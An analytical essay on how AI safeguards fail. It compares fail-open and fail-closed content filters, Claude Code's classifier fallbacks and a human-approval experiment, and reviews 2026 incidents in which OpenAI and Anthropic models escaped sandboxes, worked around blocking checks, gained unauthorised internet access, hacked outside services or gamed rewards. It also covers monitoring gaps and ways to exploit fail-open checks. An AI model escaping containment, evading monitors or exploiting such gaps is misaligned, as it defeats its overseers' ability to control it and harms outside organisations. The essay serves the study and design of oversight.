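Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models. Its content filter checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The service returns an error if the filter flags a prompt, and normally withholds the text if the filter flags an answer.

In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described a service that fails open, completing requests without filtering if the filter is down or cannot finish in time. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* described the same behavior in April 2026. Microsoft's Foundry guides from May and June 2026 do not address filter outages, so they don't show whether this behavior has changed.

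When Microsoft's filter fails, the unfiltered answer arrives with the usual success code. The only sign of the failure is an error message among the filter results, "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for. In effect, Microsoft bypasses the filter and leaves each developer to choose a compensating measure. The developer's program can withhold the answer, try again or send the text to another filter, but a program that doesn't check for the message will show the answer to the user.

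Even a developer who follows the advice can miss the marker. The field that contains it is named "content_filter_result" on the 2024 page and "content_filter_results" on the 2026 page. A program that checks only for the wrong name will treat an unfiltered answer as filtered. If an application displays text as the model produces it, the user may also have read part of the answer before the marker arrives.

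To see how much a fail-open rule matters, suppose an application handles a million requests a day, and one in 1,000 would produce an answer that the filter should block. The filter returns no result for 0.1 per cent of requests and misses 5 per cent of the harmful answers it does check.

| Cause | Harmful answers that reach users each day |
|---|---|
| Filter checks the answer but misses the harm | About 50 |
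| Filter gives no verdict and the service fails open | 1 |

On an average day, outages add very little to the harm that the filter already misses. A fail-closed rule would block 999 harmless requests that day to prevent one harmful answer. But outages are often concentrated in time. If the filter is down for an hour, about 42 harmful answers get through instead of about two. The calculation also counts all harmful answers equally, which is reasonable for rude replies from a shopping assistant but not for an agent that might delete a company's database.

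### Gateways that block the request

As of May 2026, when the product was still in beta, Databricks' guardrails instead blocked the request by default if a check failed, timed out or gave an unreadable reply. The company's reason is that a brief classifier failure should not let anyone bypass a safety or privacy policy.

The drawback is that the application now depends on the classifier as well as on the main model. A customer can have three blocking checks on each request and three more on each answer. If each of the six independently fails to return a verdict 0.1 per cent of the time, about 0.6 per cent of requests fail for that reason alone. Databricks lets customers reduce these failures by naming a backup model, which takes over if the first is overloaded or returns a server error.

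Databricks also recommends that customers use one classifier endpoint for all guardrails of the same type, because this keeps the records in one place. But if that endpoint goes down without a backup, every application that relies on it stops at once. This would be a common-cause failure, as when the San Francisco power cut stopped many driverless cars together.

Databricks makes an exception to its fail-closed rule for new guardrails that customers run in "log" mode, which records what the guardrail would have done but blocks nothing. If the check fails in this mode, the request passes silently. This is sensible for a trial, but the guardrail gives no protection if the customer forgets to switch it to its enforcing mode. An icon in the list of guardrails marks the ones in log mode.

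The software company WSO2 makes a gateway that sends text to Azure Content Safety, the Microsoft service whose classifiers Foundry's guardrails also use. According to WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, the gateway returns an error by default if the call to Microsoft fails, but customers can choose to let requests continue. The developer of a filter therefore does not determine whether the finished product fails open or closed.

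The AISIX gateway normally lets the operator choose whether to fail open when a check is unavailable. There are exceptions. For example, the gateway can hold back an answer until a check has read it. If none of the held text is in a form the check can read, the gateway refuses the answer even if the operator has chosen to fail open.

| Product | When a check gives no verdict | Can the customer change this? |
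|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI (April 2026) | The request completes, with an error marker | The customer's own program can withhold the answer |
| Databricks | The gateway blocks the request | Log mode lets it through |
| WSO2 | The gateway returns an error | A setting lets it through |
| AISIX | The operator's setting normally decides | Yes, with exceptions |

### Claude Code's graded fallbacks

A gateway that handles a single request can do little besides allow or block it. An agent may work for hours and take hundreds of actions that vary widely in risk, so it can still do part of its work safely when its classifier is unavailable.

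Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and uses the network. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that change something. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, auto mode was the default for new interactive terminal sessions by November 2026.

Even when the classifier is available, it reviews only some actions. Claude Code first applies any specific rules the user has written. It then automatically approves most reads, along with edits in the user's working folder, except for certain protected files. Most other actions, such as running a command that contacts an outside server, go to the classifier.

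If the classifier stops responding while Claude is fixing a bug, Claude can still read and edit the code, but it cannot run an unreviewed command to install the corrected program on a server. If retries keep failing, Anthropic advises continuing with read-only tasks and returning to the blocked action later. This is restricted operation, because Claude keeps working with fewer permissions. The restriction addresses the right hazard, since the actions that continue never depended on the classifier.

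Claude Code can get its verdicts from Anthropic's server or from a classifier that it calls directly. If the server does not offer reviews for a session, Claude Code uses the classifier instead. This replaces one automatic check with another, much like bringing a standby pump into service.

If the server offers reviews but gives no verdict on a particular action, Claude Code denies the action. Claude learns from the denial message whether another attempt might help, and Claude Code sometimes imposes a short wait first. If ten of Claude's responses in a row get no verdict, Claude Code stops the turn, which is the work Claude does in reply to one message. The user can send another message to start again, and the count returns to zero. Some denials do not count towards the ten, such as when a customer's add-on changes the action after the review.

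A reactor's allowed outage time limits the risk from running without a safeguard. Claude Code's similar limit of ten adds little protection, because Claude Code has already denied every action that failed to get a verdict. Stopping the turn mainly saves the user from paying for useless attempts and makes the outage obvious. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied each of these actions but never stopped the turn.

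Anthropic can also turn auto mode off centrally. A session that would have started in auto mode then starts in manual mode, where the user approves or rejects actions. Auto mode stays off for the rest of that session even if Anthropic turns it back on, so the user has to start a new session to use it again. If Claude Code runs in an automated process with nobody to ask, manual mode denies any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for approval in advance.

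Claude can delegate part of a task to a subagent, which works separately and reports back. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, its actions while it works, and the work and final report at the end. If the classifier is unavailable for this last review, Claude Code still delivers the report and attaches a note to verify the work before acting on it. (A stronger security warning is for reports that the classifier has flagged, or that a separate safety check has refused to review.)

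| Event | Response | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is down | Most reads and edits in the working folder continue | Restricted operation |
| The server gives no verdict on an action | Claude Code denies that action | Restricted operation |
| Ten responses in a row bring no verdict | The turn stops | Shutdown |
| Anthropic has turned auto mode off | The session starts in manual mode | Bypass, with a person as the compensating measure |
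| Nobody has reviewed a subagent's final report | Claude receives it with a note | Bypass, with a written caution as the compensating measure |

Claude Code therefore fails closed for actions but open for a subagent's report. This difference is defensible because a report has no effect until Claude acts on it, and most consequential actions still need the classifier's approval. But the note is a weak substitute for the classifier, since it relies on Claude to find problems in work that Claude delegated. A false statement in the report could also lead Claude to make a bad edit in the working folder, and the classifier would not review that edit.

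Denying an action is usually harmless, but it can cause harm when a task is half finished. If Claude has stopped a company's website to update it and the classifier then fails, Claude Code denies the restart, and the website stays down until the classifier recovers or a person steps in. This is a small transition risk like the one in a reactor shutdown, because the agent needs the missing safeguard to finish what it started.

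### Is human approval a safer fallback?

Whether manual mode is a good substitute for the classifier depends on how well people review commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The experiment changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command never ran.

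The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Replacing the classifier with a person would have let through 910 dangerous commands instead of 116, nearly eight times as many.

Adding a person to a working classifier would also have achieved little. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers blocked only six, or about 5 per cent. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have blocked about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

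These people did far worse than control-room operators in the process industries, who typically miss one alarm in ten. One likely reason is that alarms signal a problem, whereas permission prompts also appear before ordinary commands. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't establish Anthropic's inference that many approve by reflex, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless.

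The decline over a session is better evidence of habit. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. British train drivers who cancel a warning horn without thinking show the same tendency. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report randomizing whether the dangerous prompt came early or late, so habit may explain only part of the decline.

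The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew somebody was evaluating them. The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its classifier would have stopped.

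Anthropic also benefits from the result because it sells Claude Code. It published the experiment in an announcement that auto mode would become the default, where it also claimed that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. This interest is a reason to replicate the experiment, but it can hardly explain the whole gap between 14 and 89 per cent.

Anthropic also compared people with the classifier on real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than Anthropic's other one because users chose their own mode, and cautious users may choose manual mode for the most dangerous work. Anthropic recommends that people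 review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Outside organisations have tested the classifier, but without human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on synthetic attacks against the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions hidden in outside content could take control of an agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier was only 0.09 per cent, so this test shows very little about how much protection the classifier adds.

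The experiment also differs from a fallback because its testers saw a stream of routine prompts, whereas a person who normally works in auto mode may see one only occasionally. For example, when a conversation becomes too long for Claude Code's own classifier and Claude Code cannot shorten it, the user gets a prompt for the action that the classifier could not check. Claude Code also resumes asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Such a rare prompt is more like an alarm, and people may read it more carefully. The early-session rate of 17 per cent gives some reason to doubt this, since most testers approved the dangerous command even before they had seen many prompts.

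For a short outage, denying the action is therefore safer than asking a person, unless the action is needed to finish a task already under way. A backup classifier also seems better than human approval if it performs about as well as the original. Human approval is most useful for a few important actions, explained well enough for the user to see why each decision matters. It seems least suitable as a replacement for the classifier when the user would have to answer routine prompts for hours.

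Switching to manual mode can also remove more protection than the experiment suggests, because many users have written rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance. As of June 2026, 5 per cent of active users of the command-line version allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules that Anthropic considers almost as broad. Auto mode suspends these rules and sends the commands to the classifier, but the rules apply again in manual mode. If Anthropic turns auto mode off, Claude can therefore run many commands for these users without the classifier or a person checking them.

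## How did AI developers respond when safeguards failed in training, testing and internal use?

Claude Code's fallbacks take effect within seconds, but AI developers' decisions about unreleased models are larger and take longer. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found that, during training, testing or internal use, some of their models had reached systems that should have been off limits. Each company stopped only part of this work and restarted most of that part within weeks.

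Much of the work was reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. The model often has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can access. They also use monitors, many of them AI models, to look for unwanted behaviour.

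### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it began to get around its restrictions. In one test, it had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but it escaped its sandbox and posted them on a public website. In another case, it worked around a check that had blocked it.

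The sandbox had a weakness that earlier models had not found because they usually stopped trying when blocked. The new model kept trying and found the weakness after an hour. Other controls checked each action separately, so they could allow every step of a sequence that led to an unacceptable outcome.

OpenAI paused all internal use of the model. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July. It did not say when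 the pause began or how long it lasted.

Replaying old failures is a sensible test, but passing it is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI had used those failures to design the new safeguards, so the test shows little about how they would handle new kinds of misbehaviour. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on that machine if it hadn't timed out. The final decision also rests with a user, and Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts gives some reason to doubt that users will stop a dangerous action.

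### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a sandboxed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models were taking a test of their hacking ability. Developers often run such tests with some safeguards switched off, because they can learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack anything. This is a deliberate bypass, and the sandbox is the compensating measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the test relied on the sandbox for protection that several safeguards normally provided.

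Monitoring was also incomplete. It focused on internal use of the most advanced models and on their main training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's staged response to the incident. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and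 tests continued, as did other research and work on customer products.

A second problem overlapped with the first. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so that the pause would delay it less than other work.

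OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. Before the large run, the company had used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. This order is reasonable because a failure in a small run should do less harm. But small runs may not reveal behaviour that appears only with a more capable model, and the long-running model had surprised OpenAI with such behaviour earlier in the year.

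### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI also wrote a rule for future alerts. In its expanded monitoring system, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

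This is the closest these cases come to a reactor's completion time. The deadline is fixed in advance, and uncertainty leads to a pause. The monitoring takes considerable computing power, roughly 20 per cent as much as the model activity it covers.

OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident to test the expanded system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident, so even a slow human response could have prevented the breach. However, the replay tested only detection, and preventing the breach would also have required someone or something to stop the model after the alert.

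### The September pause

On 20 September an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as planned, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). If the alert had the highest priority, the 30-minute rule called for a pause about two hours earlier.

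The incident also casts doubt on the conditions under which training had resumed in August. OpenAI had said that its new network controls were designed so that a single compromise would not give a model unauthorised access to the internet. A month later, one configuration error appears to have given a model that access. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers.

OpenAI paused its other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with internal use of those models with tools. This pause was broader than the one in August, although the known harm was much smaller. In at least one exception to the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking abilities, to look for weaknesses in isolated copies of its own systems. A reactor crew similarly tests the remaining pumps after one has failed, but OpenAI's test required the kind of model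 that the safeguards are supposed to contain.

On 1 October, after an 11-day pause, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then the company had fixed flaws that the agents had found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It decided not to resume training the model that had caused the incident.

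The agents had escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI said only that it had found no remaining route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". Routes that were difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice, could still have existed. The decision to resume therefore relied partly on the ability to stop a model after an alert, which had failed on 20 September.

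OpenAI has kept one restriction that it set up before the September incident. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them a stored copy of part of the web instead. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would be. This vagueness becomes a problem when the company wants to lift the restriction, because almost any improvement could then count as enough.

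### Anthropic's partial halt

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual hacking safeguards, again for testing, and an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

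In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment. It paused external tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities, and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are the sets of tasks, tools and scoring rules used in training, for several weeks. The company resumed this work in parts:

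| Work | Condition for resuming | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hacking tests | A classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
| External hacking tests | Outside testers check isolation before each test, state the limits in the prompt and monitor in real time | Running |
| Most reinforcement learning | A similar classifier in the riskier environments | Running |
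| Some high-risk environments | Manual review | Paused |
| Other high-risk environments | An updated classifier | Paused |

These conditions match the restrictions to the hazard better than a single restart date would. Manual review is the least convincing condition, because Anthropic had earlier found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for too long. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

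Unlike a halt to training, a halt to testing also leaves the developer knowing less about the model. Developers use tests of hacking ability to judge how strong a model's safeguards need to be before release. Stopping these tests protects outsiders from them, but it is clearly safer only if the developer also delays the model's release.

Anthropic had already made two smaller stops that year. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after the model began to game its rewards, and restarted from an earlier saved copy. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults, and reinstated each only after somebody had fixed it.

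That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic later acknowledged that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The criteria did not include the hazard behind the July disclosures, so teams could meet all of them while the hazard remained.

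### Pauses promised in advance

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in certain dangerous fields. Models with "Critical" capability also need safeguards during development. This second requirement gave OpenAI a reason to restrict Astra in August before it was sure the model had reached "Critical".

But these levels describe what a model can do, not whether a sandbox or monitor is working, so they are a poor guide to how quickly to respond to an escaped model or when to restart training afterwards. OpenAI said it needed an approach that extended beyond the framework, and by 18 August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

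Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had promised that the company would not develop more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed this advance commitment to pause. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, a critical blog post drawing on TIME magazine's review of the policy, Anthropic instead promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

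The company reasoned that it could not sensibly bind itself alone while competitors carried on. If a careful developer stops and a less careful one takes the lead, the overall danger may rise, much as a forced shutdown can make a reactor less safe. Anthropic took a consistent position in August, when it called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

The new conditions arguably leave little of the promise. A company in second place has no commitment to delay, even if its safeguards are inadequate. The leader must delay only if it also judges the risk to be significant, and Anthropic itself decides whether it is the leader and whether the risk is significant. The rule in force at Southall had a similar weakness, since it required a train with a failed warning system to be withdrawn only if this caused no delay. Anthropic's exception has a better justification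 than avoiding a late train, but it also makes the response depend on something other than the state of the safeguard.

The competitive argument is also hard to check, because nobody has a record of what happens when a leading AI developer stops for six months, whereas nuclear plant operators can count how often shutdowns cause trouble. The argument applies mainly to long, company-wide pauses. Suspending some training environments for a few weeks is unlikely to let a competitor take the lead, so a firm promise to do that would carry much less competitive risk than the promise Anthropic dropped.

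Anthropic did make such stops, though it had not promised to. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused the riskier part of its training. This partial pause was compatible with the earlier statement, which concerned a general pause.

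These cases are evidence that developers will sometimes stop valuable work without a specific rule requiring it. They are weaker evidence of how developers would act if a failure were easier to keep private, because the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's July incidents affected other organisations. Axios also notes that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, which gives them reason to look careful but also to avoid falling behind.

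### What outsiders could check

The companies themselves supplied almost all the information about what stopped and why it restarted, often after the work had resumed.

| Pause | Length | Company's account | Status on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not disclosed | 20 July | Limited access restored weeks earlier |
| OpenAI's training of models intended for release | Two weeks | 18 August | Over |
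| OpenAI's largest training run | Until 28 August | 18 August | On hold |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks | 31 August | Mostly over |
| OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | 25 September | In force |

OpenAI disclosed the end of the last pause on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An outside expert who thought the fixes inadequate could not have objected before training restarted.

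The best independent evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety. Each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

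They also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the activity of OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. With that coverage, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous actions in the activity it checks would catch only 68 to 85 per cent of all dangerous actions, assuming these are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored activity. A company that published only the monitor's success rate would leave out this difference.

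The review shows that outsiders can test a developer's claims in some depth, but it is a limited check on the pauses. It assessed the monitoring system as of 21 July, before most of the August changes and two months before the September incident. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. The company could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

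METR separately reviewed the Hugging Face incident. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic had already restarted most of the work by the end of August but was still planning a METR review of its own incidents.

AI developers still make most decisions to proceed internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety reviews before each stage from training to release, overseen by an internal advisory group and a board committee. A US reactor owner also makes many of its own safety judgements, but under a licence that the public can read and that the owner cannot change without the regulator's approval.

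## Can a tiered fallback policy for an AI system be justified?

A developer that keeps an AI system running with a safeguard out of service is claiming that the added risk is acceptable. A tiered fallback policy makes that claim in advance. For each safeguard that might fail, it fixes what the system may still do, for how long, and what must happen before normal work resumes. The argument for such a policy has five premises:

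1. Staff or software notice the outage quickly.
2. The remaining safeguards are adequate for the tasks that the policy still allows.
3. A limit keeps the total exposure small.
4. The fallback works when the outage comes.
5. Normal operation resumes only when there is evidence that the safeguard works again.

If all five conditions hold, the outage adds a small, roughly known risk. Whether that risk is worth accepting depends on what would be lost by stopping the system.

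### The cost of failing closed

Suppose a model is available 99.9 per cent of the time, the check that screens its requests is available 99.5 per cent of the time, and the two fail independently. If the service fails closed, it works only when both are available, which is 0.999 × 0.995, or about 99.4 per cent of the time. In a 30-day month, customers lose about 4.3 hours of service, compared with 0.7 if the service kept running without the check.

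If the service fails open, customers notice nothing, but the check is absent for 0.005 × 720 = 3.6 hours. At a million requests a day, 150,000 requests go through unscreened. If the check would have stopped one request in 100,000, 1.5 of them are harmful. If attackers exploit the outage and raise that rate a hundredfold, 150 are harmful.

On an ordinary day, failing closed therefore refuses about 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. If each refusal costs a customer 10 cents' worth of trouble, failing closed is worthwhile only when a harmful request does more than $10,000 of damage. During the attack, the threshold drops to about $100.

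A tiered policy can do better than answering every request or refusing every request if some kinds of request are much safer than others. Suppose 80 per cent of requests are simple ones, such as summarising a document, and these account for only 5 per cent of the harmful requests. While the safety function is out of service, the system could answer the simple requests and refuse the rest.

| Policy during the 3.6 hours | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests let through | Harmful requests let through under attack |
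|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | About 150,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail open | 0 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Answer only simple requests | About 30,000 | 0.075 | 7.5 |

The last row depends almost entirely on the 80 and 5 per cent figures. A company can estimate both from its own records, because the check in this example stops about 300 requests a month and staff can count them by type. But 7.5 is too low if attackers who know the policy disguise dangerous requests as requests for document summaries.

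### Noticing the outage

Some AI checks, such as the AISIX check attached to a deleted team, fail without producing an error, so no fallback starts.

The remedy is a regular test, as it is for a trip valve, but software is much easier to test. Once a minute, a program can send the service a request that the check should block. A failure then stays hidden for half a minute on average, while about 350 requests pass unchecked. With one test a day, about 500,000 would pass. The test request must take the same route as a customer's request. If it goes straight to the classifier, the classifier will block it even when it is disconnected from the customers' traffic.

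A check that has become less accurate is harder to spot than one that has stopped working. The check in the example stops about ten requests a day. If that number varies only by chance, a day with none should occur about once in 22,000 days, so it almost certainly means a fault. But a day with five or fewer should occur about once in 15 days even without a fault. Staff might therefore need several days to notice that the check had lost half its effectiveness.

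One safeguard can also reveal that another has failed. OpenAI's monitor did this in September by detecting the model's use of the configuration error, not the error itself, so in process-industry terms, a real demand revealed the fault.

### Whether the remaining safeguards are enough

Permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send messages can leak the records. A fallback policy should therefore approve whole sets of permissions and check which remaining safeguards cover each set.

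The remaining safeguards may also share the weaknesses of the model they are supposed to control. The invented reactor's relief valve has little in common with its trip, but many AI monitors are themselves AI models that process the same text as the model they monitor, so the same passage may cause both to fail. Suppose a classifier and a backup monitor each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If they fail independently, 1 per cent of harmful actions get past both. If three in ten of the classifier's misses also get past the monitor because of a shared weakness, the figure is at least 3 per cent. OpenAI describes a related dependence, in which a monitor's task is easier if the model writes out its intention to cheat.

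The best reply is that the fallback policy should rely on safeguards that do not interpret text. Persuasive wording cannot open a network barrier, although a model may find a flaw in the barrier. OpenAI combines limits on a model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet.

Nuclear plants test their diesel generators every month and keep the results, so reactor analysts can estimate how often a generator fails to start. AI developers have no comparable record of serious accidents, and a new model may behave differently from the one that produced the existing data. They can partly make up for this by switching off the classifier in an isolated copy of the service, having a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) attack the copy, and counting the successful attacks.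 No reactor owner would try a comparable experiment. The count covers only the attacks that the team thought of.

### Limits counted in actions

A reactor can sometimes run for 20 days without a cooling train because demands on it are rare. The AI service in the example handles about 700 requests a minute, so even a short time limit can permit a lot of harm. A limit on the number of requests controls the exposure more directly:

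**requests allowed = acceptable number of harmful requests per outage ÷ share of requests that are harmful**

Suppose the company accepts an average of 0.01 harmful requests per outage. If one unscreened request in 100,000 is harmful, the company can answer 0.01 ÷ 0.00001 = 1,000 requests, which arrive in 86 seconds. If it answers only simple requests, of which about one in 1.6 million is harmful, it can answer 16,000, which arrive in 29 minutes. Under the hundredfold attack, the limit for simple requests falls to 160, which arrive in 17 seconds.

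These results favour failing closed for everything except restricted work. They also show why a limit on the number of requests is better than a time limit. If attackers flood the service, they reach the request limit sooner, whereas a time limit lets them send as many requests as they can before it expires. A request limit does not correct for a higher proportion of harmful requests, however, so the company should calculate it using the proportion it expects under attack.

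A broken classifier can attract attackers, who may even cause the outage by overloading it, whereas a broken diesel generator doesn't make the grid fail more often. Attackers can also exploit brief, random failures. If a fail-open check gives no verdict on one request in 200, an attacker who keeps repeating a harmful request has an even chance of getting it through unscreened within about 140 attempts. This attack is easy to defend against, because the check will flag most of the earlier attempts and the service can suspend the account.

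A limit on the number of actions does not protect against a single irreversible one. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database does all the damage in one step, whereas a reactor accident normally requires several further failures. The policy can prevent this by making actions reversible. Emails can wait in an outbox, edits can go to a copy, and deleted files can move to a folder that staff can restore them from. When the classifier returns, it can screen this work before it takes effect.

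### Testing the stop and the restart

The failure of OpenAI's automatic stop in September caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Like other safeguards, a fallback can be out of service without anyone knowing.

OpenAI's answer was Control Room, a central system it announced in November 2026. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After an order to stop a job, the model can produce output for it for at most another 35 seconds, even if the job's own code ignores the order. If Control Room fails, all requests are blocked. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this fail-closed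 rule applied first to research on the most advanced models and was to extend to other research within days.

This design fixes the September weakness, but an agent that acts every five seconds can still take seven more actions in 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the underlying research program may keep running after it loses access to the model. A script the model has already launched could presumably still do harm. OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

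A company can measure how reliably it can stop an AI system by testing the stop repeatedly. About 300 successes in a row would give 95 per cent confidence that the stop fails less than once in 100 attempts. Running that many tests is feasible for software, but tests on a quiet day may not show how the stop performs when servers are overloaded and staff are busy.

Staff should also test the classifier before returning it to service, because it may respond again but still give wrong answers. They should find the cause of the outage, send test requests by the normal route and screen the work done during the outage. They should also keep a running total of requests across outages. If the classifier fails every hour and each failure brings a fresh allowance of 16,000 requests, the limit barely restricts the total. Reactor rules prevent the same abuse by not resetting the time limit after each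 new failure.

### Safety cases

A developer can set out this evidence in a safety case for others to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper distinguishes an inability case, which argues that a model cannot do serious harm, from a control case, which argues that safeguards will prevent it. A fallback policy belongs in a control case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly ties a safety case to a particular context. An outage changes that context, so a case written for normal operation does not automatically cover the outage.

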